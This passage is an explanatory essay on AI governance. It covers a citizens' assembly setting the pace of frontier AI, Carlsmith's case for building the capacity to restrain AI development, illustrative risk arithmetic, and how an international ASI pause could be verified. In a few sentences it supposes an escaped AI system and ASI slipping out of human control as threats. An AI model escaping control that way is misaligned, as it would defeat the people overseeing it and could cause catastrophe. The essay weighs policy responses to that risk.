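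*Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026) would give the decision to a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of laboratories and governments. An assembly could legitimately decide how much risk people should accept, or whether to end a long pause. But it would be too slow to respond to an escaped AI system, so technical staff would need authority to act in an emergency.

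### Why prepare for restraint that may prove a mistake

Joe Carlsmith works at Anthropic but speaks for himself in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026). He argues that countries should build the ability to restrain AI even though they may later have good reasons not to use it. He thinks that in some realistic cases humanity will survive only if it slows down. Anyone who accepts this but refuses to prepare is, in effect, deciding that "our plan is to die" in those cases.

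Carlsmith supports the argument with rough arithmetic. About 0.75% of people die each year, and he puts the yearly chance of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI at 0.1%. Even if a safe ASI would end both dangers, another year of delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk from misaligned AI by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point, depending on how much weight one gives to future generations. He expects safety research to achieve this easily for a few years, though perhaps not for decades.

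The death rate Carlsmith uses is less than a third of Bostrom's 2.5%. Carlsmith's figure is more accurate for a short delay because it reflects how many people actually die in a year. Over several decades the population would age, and Bostrom's figure would become more realistic.

A particular restraint could still do more harm than good. Carlsmith worries most that an international scheme would concentrate power in one project or one dominant country. Restraint could also give authoritarian states time to catch up, or provoke a backlash without making anyone safer. He therefore wants governments to keep weighing the harms and benefits, and thinks they might reasonably lift a restraint while some serious risk of misalignment remains.

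Restarting development is also harder between rivals than within one country. An American regulator can read a company's secret methods, decide whether its next model is safe, and keep the methods from competitors. An international body would have Chinese and American staff, and each government would expect the other to learn whatever it submitted. Leaked methods could help secret projects, which would shorten how long a pause could hold. Sharing all the methods openly would solve the trust problem, but the leading country would give up its lead.

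Preparing the brakes carries its own risks. Suppose there is a 25% chance that later evidence will favour restraint, that the brakes would then work half the time, and that working brakes would cut the risk of catastrophe by 20 percentage points. Building them would lower the overall risk by 2.5 points. If the same inspection powers made a lasting dictatorship one point more likely, and we considered that as bad as the catastrophe, the benefit would fall to 1.5 points. It could disappear if developers took more risks because they trusted the brakes. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why the design of the brakes matters even if nobody ever uses them.

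### A reader who expects ASI soon

A reader might think that ASI could arrive within five years, that making it safe will require fundamentally new ideas, and that inspectors would miss many violations. The first two beliefs support a moratorium, but the third seems to rule it out.

Suppose someone puts the chance of catastrophe at 60% if the race continues, 30% if a pause holds, and 70% if a pause fails, because whoever built ASI in secret would take less care. If the pause holds with probability *h*, the risk is 70 − 40*h* percent, which is lower than 60% when *h* is above 25%. This person should therefore support a pause with more than a 25% chance of holding, even if it will probably fail.

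A more optimistic person might put the three risks at 10%, 5% and 30%. The pause would then need an 80% chance of holding. Even if both people had the same low opinion of inspectors, only the pessimist should accept a pause that depends on them.

The other options suit this reader less well. Under careful development, companies would have to apply safety methods that the reader thinks do not exist. A global sole developer needs inspections as good as those for a pause on superintelligence, and would be trying to build something the reader thinks nobody yet knows how to control. A pause on all new AI leaves fewer loopholes on paper, but it prohibits more, so inspectors who cannot enforce the narrower pause will do worse at enforcing this one.

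The best choice is therefore an ASI pause built around what inspectors can already see, mainly large data centres and chip sales. It should start with the largest training runs while governments develop better ways to check compliance, because entering the pause in stages could take longer than the time left. The pause would probably last years, not decades, and safety research should begin immediately.

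If China refused to join, Lifland's fallback of slow development would suit only readers who think an American ASI is significantly more likely to be safe than a Chinese one. If both would almost certainly escape control, American companies would gain nothing by resuming and might cause the disaster sooner.
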